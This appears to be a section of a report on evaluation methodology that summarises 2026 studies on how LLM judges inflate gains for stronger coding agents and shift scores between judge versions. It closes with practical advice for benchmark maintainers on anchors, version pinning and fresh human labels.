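Developers often compare a new version of a model with the old one by having the same judge grade the outputs of both. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested whether a fixed judge makes this comparison fair. The main data were bug fixes from 35 public coding agents on 250 issues from SWE-bench Verified. Three language models judged each fix from the issue and the changed code alone, and the software's own tests provided the reference verdicts. Before collecting any judgments, Li chose 20 pairs of successive versions to compare.

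For the typical agent, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted about 66% of failed fixes, and GPT-6 Sol accepted 40%. The judges were more lenient towards better agents. On the same issues, they accepted failed fixes from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. The rank correlation between an agent's success rate and the judges' leniency towards it averaged 0.82. A follow-up on eight configurations of another agent system found the same pattern.

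This tends to inflate measured improvements. Across the 60 comparisons (20 pairs and three judges), the judges overstated the new version's gain by 2.8 points on average. In eight comparisons, the judge showed a significant improvement but the tests did not, and in three the judge missed one that the tests showed. After one update to an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of solved issues fell by 0.4 points according to the tests but rose by 8.0 and 9.6 points according to two of the judges. No judge showed a significant decline where the tests showed a significant improvement.

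Li then corrected each new version's score with the judge's error rates on the old version. The average error of the comparisons rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points, and 59 of the 60 became less accurate. The judges' typical J was only 0.19 to 0.38, so the formula magnified every difference between the versions. PPI++ with fresh labels on both versions was reliable, but using the judge narrowed the intervals only slightly. With 80 labelled issues, the average width was 14.2 points, compared with 14.9 without a judge.

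In a second dataset of customer-service conversations, GPT-6 Sol put the worse agent 17.8 points ahead, although the reference put it nine points behind. The judge's instructions forbade agents from using a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. The better agent often broke this rule, but the reference checked only the final state of the database, so the judge and the reference were partly measuring different things.

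The tests in the coding data can also be wrong. Another language model reviewed a sample of fixes that had failed the tests but that most judges had accepted, and it disputed 23% of the test verdicts. It disputed them no more often for strong agents than for weak ones. The judges had no reference solution, and a judge with a good reference explanation should accept far fewer wrong answers. Even with one, better models' mistakes may be harder to catch, so a new model needs its own human labels.

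### When the judge changes

Replacing the judge can change scores even if the answers stay the same. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested the common assumption that newer judges are stricter. They fixed their design and analysis in advance, then had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same machine learning proposals. The shifts below are in standard deviations of the scores. Anchors are 48 proposals set aside to check the judges, half of which the researchers had picked as clearly sound or clearly flawed.

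| Change of judge | Shift on anchors | Shift on other proposals | Change in the top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |

Gemma's shift on the other proposals was small enough to be chance, so its anchors may have made the change look larger than it was. Some of the turnover in the top 30% may also be chance, because scores vary between runs of the same judge.

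Mistral's problem was more serious than leniency. The new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so its top 30% depended largely on how ties were broken. The change replaced 59% of the old selection, not much less than the 70% that random choice would have replaced. The new version still listed specific defects and wrote a different justification for each proposal. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores, and the scores didn't cluster this way when the same model reviewed code.

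Zhang and Yang propose checking a new judge with about 200 calls on anchors before using it. If only the average has moved, the old and new scores can be put on one scale. If the ranking has changed, the new judge has to rescore everything. If most of the new judge's scores are identical, it shouldn't be used.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, studied judges that companies host and can change or withdraw. Twelve judges scored 2,377 student essays, and the study compared an older model with a newer one in five cases. Strictness shifted in all five, by as much as 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. These shifts may come partly from the hosting service rather than the models. One judge became unavailable during the study.

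Correlation with human scores would have missed most of the differences in strictness between judges. On essays scored on a 1,000-point scale, every judge's correlation was between 0.47 and 0.56, but the strictest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on the same essays. Rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays detected four of the five shifts between judge versions, and detecting the smallest would have required about 100 essays. Switching to a new judge was alone responsible for an apparent 133-point fall in student performance, and adjusting the scores with human-graded anchors reduced that fall to 0.1 points.

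### Rechecking in practice

Benchmark maintainers should fix the judge's exact version where the provider allows it, and publish that version with the prompt, settings and grading dates. They also need an anchor set of saved answers with human verdicts. For the library benchmark, this set would include unusual paraphrases, vague explanations, reversed directions and missing conditions. It should also include a random sample of real answers, with results reported separately, because hand-picked cases can exaggerate a shift in the judge's grading.

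| What changed | What to rerun | New human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Judge or hosting service | The new judge on the anchors, then on every model's saved answers | None if the anchors include a random sample from each model |
| Judge's prompt | The same | New items if the old anchors guided the rewrite |
| Graded model | The judge on the anchors, to confirm that it still behaves the same | A random sample of the new model's answers |
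| Reference set | Every answer to the corrected questions | Any labels that relied on the old reference |

Anchors can't replace new human labels when the graded model changes. They contain only answers from before the change, so the judge can repeat every old verdict and still accept a larger share of the new model's mistakes. When the judge changes instead, the human labels remain valid, and running the new judge on the labeled answers gives its error rates.

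If a new judge repeats all 200 verdicts on a random anchor sample, it probably changes fewer than 1.5% of verdicts on similar answers. Even a rate that low could matter for long lists under exact set match, so the check should also compare scores for whole answers.

The benchmark should publish its answers with every verdict and human label, so that other researchers can apply a different correction even after the provider withdraws the judge.
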